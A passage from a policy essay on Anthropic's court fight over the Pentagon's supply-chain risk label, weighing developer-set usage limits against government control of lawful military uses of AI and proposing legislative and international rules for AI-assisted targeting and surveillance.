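According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, whatever the motive. CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, but Bot Mutiny supports this account, quoting the majority as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had objected that it could not access a deployed model. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training.

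Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought words such as "sabotage" showed Congress had deceptive acts in mind. She also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

Henderson's worry seems justified, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, refused nearly all of the veterans' questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' test. Those refusals could also count as denying a function under the majority's definition. The law still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth make what it called "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

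The wording of the two laws explains most of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about free speech after looking at much the same events. Lin concluded that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, and the majority concluded that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. There is evidence for both motives. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, announced with a complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", is hard to explain except as punishment. A decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems could have followed from the contract dispute alone.

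Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, and Axios expected it to appeal the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work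 for it, but the wider blacklist is blocked.

### The case for a developer's limits

Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the limits were based on knowledge of how these models fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

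The evidence on fabrication and missing validation supports him, and so does an argument from the government's own lawyers. At a hearing in July, they said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Michigan Public reports. They offered this as a reason to distrust Anthropic. But if testers cannot tell whether a supplier has hidden a flaw in a model, they will also struggle to find accidental flaws in any supplier's models. That is a good reason not to let any of these models choose and attack targets alone.

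However, an argument from reliability would no longer hold if a later model passed a suitable test. Anthropic would then have to drop the limit or find another reason for it. Outsiders can't tell how far Claude falls short or what result would satisfy the company, because no error rate for targeting has been published. Anthropic also objected that giving up its limits would betray the purpose for which its founders created the company. A company may refuse work on moral grounds, but an army can't use that reason to judge whether the model works.

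Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance, saying that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law "was not written to address". Software can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from records that are each legal to buy. If so, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection until the law is updated. This is a serious objection to "any lawful use" clauses, and it applies to targeting too, since no law sets a maximum error rate for target files.

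### The case for leaving it to the government

The Pentagon answered that an accountable government, not its suppliers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

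This is a strong argument against company control during an operation. An officer whose base is under missile attack should not have to call a company for permission to use software. Some people who welcome Anthropic's limits would also not welcome another developer's. If a supplier's owner disliked an American ally and barred the use of its model to defend that country, most people would want the elected government to be able to overrule the owner. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

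The argument is weaker against limits that a supplier states before it sells. A supplier that refuses the buyer's terms has no veto if the buyer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier made Anthropic's limits harder to avoid, but that was a reason for the Pentagon to buy from several companies, as it now does.

The accountability argument also depends on someone being able to hold the government to account. The Pentagon's Minab review is still unpublished, the texts of its AI contracts are secret, and the foreigners at risk from its strikes have no vote. This does not make Anthropic a better authority, since those foreigners have no say over it either, but it does suggest that neither a secretary's order nor a private contract should be final. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*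 (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as saying that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, though Congress could still direct how they do so.

### Is full autonomy the right place for a line?

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. If a weapon acts on the nominations by itself, all 20 wrong strikes go ahead. If officers have to approve each nomination and they catch half the errors, ten go ahead. If they have only seconds and catch one error in ten, 18 go ahead. Anthropic's limit forbids the first arrangement and allows the third, although the number of wrong strikes is almost the same.

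A ban on fully autonomous targeting is easy to write into a contract, and both sides can usually tell when someone has broken it. It also keeps a person in a position to refuse a strike, so an army can improve its reviews by giving officers more time or better records. How reliable a model has to be depends on what happens to its output, so it is consistent to trust Claude to write a draft for officers to review but not to fire a weapon.

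But that defence assumes the review catches the model's errors, and an officer who has only the file the model produced will miss many of them. Anthropic set the limit because mistakes have grave consequences and Claude makes too many, and that reason applies wherever reviewers catch few of them. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not know what share of the errors officers were catching.

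A developer that took its own reliability argument seriously would therefore add a condition about decision support. It might bar its model from nominating targets or writing the case for a strike until the army had measured the model's errors at that task and required someone to check the original records. Neither Anthropic's two limits nor OpenAI's reported ones include such a condition. It would be hard to enforce, but the ban on autonomous weapons was also hard to enforce.

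The surveillance limit has a similar gap. It protects Americans, but almost everyone on American target lists is a foreigner. Rosen points out that neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. Neither would prohibit the Pentagon from building an archive of a whole foreign population's phone calls, like the one Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's cloud.

### Laws, talks and a moratorium

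The law of war already limits what "any lawful use" permits, since an attack without feasible precautions is illegal regardless of who supplied the software. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a fast AI system cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. If courts accepted this argument, 20-second approvals of planned strikes would be hard to defend. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and states mostly judge their own compliance.

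National legislatures could be more specific. Rosen notes that Directive 3000.09, which sets testing rules for autonomous weapons, is internal policy and not a statute, and that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm that decision support can do to civilians. The House Armed Services Committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning would help, but writing the directive's tests into law would do more, because a later secretary could revise the directive again.

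A statute would bind every supplier, so no company would lose a contract for insisting on a safeguard that its rivals had dropped. Congress could require error rates to be measured for each targeting task and reported to its committees, even if the results stayed secret. It should probably avoid writing rules for particular models, which developers now replace within months. A majority in Congress might choose permissive rules, but it would at least have to defend them in public.

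International talks are further from producing rules. In June 2026 states and other groups met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI under a UN General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch complains that earlier international declarations used abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties. Such talks can't bind anyone, but they include America's rivals, which Congress and the Pentagon's suppliers can't regulate.

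For those talks, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, proposed an immediate moratorium on using any kind of AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". States would lift it only once they had met several conditions. People would have to be able to follow and control the systems at the speed and scale at which armies use them, and approval could not become automatic in practice. The systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and could not rely on data gathered in breach of human rights. States would also have to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force.

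The proposal covers the decision support that Anthropic's line leaves out, and Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty for autonomous weapons. The proposal's weakness is that "the basis" could mean several things. A mistranslated call can be the whole case for a strike, so a strict reading would ban machine translation of anything that ends up in a target file. A loose reading would let an army continue as before by saying that the officer's judgment was the basis. The conditions also give no figures, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system was reliable enough.

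The moratorium also applies to "any AI system", so it would ban a well-tested vehicle detector as well as a chatbot. A narrower version would bar an army from using general-purpose models to nominate targets or write the justification for a planned strike until it had validated them for that task. Linguists could still use them for first drafts of translations, and analysts could still use them to search for civilians near a target. This version would hinder an army little in emergencies, because it would apply only to strikes that can wait. Rivals might ignore it, and outsiders would find cheating hard to detect, but an army can check its own planned targets properly whether or not its enemies do.
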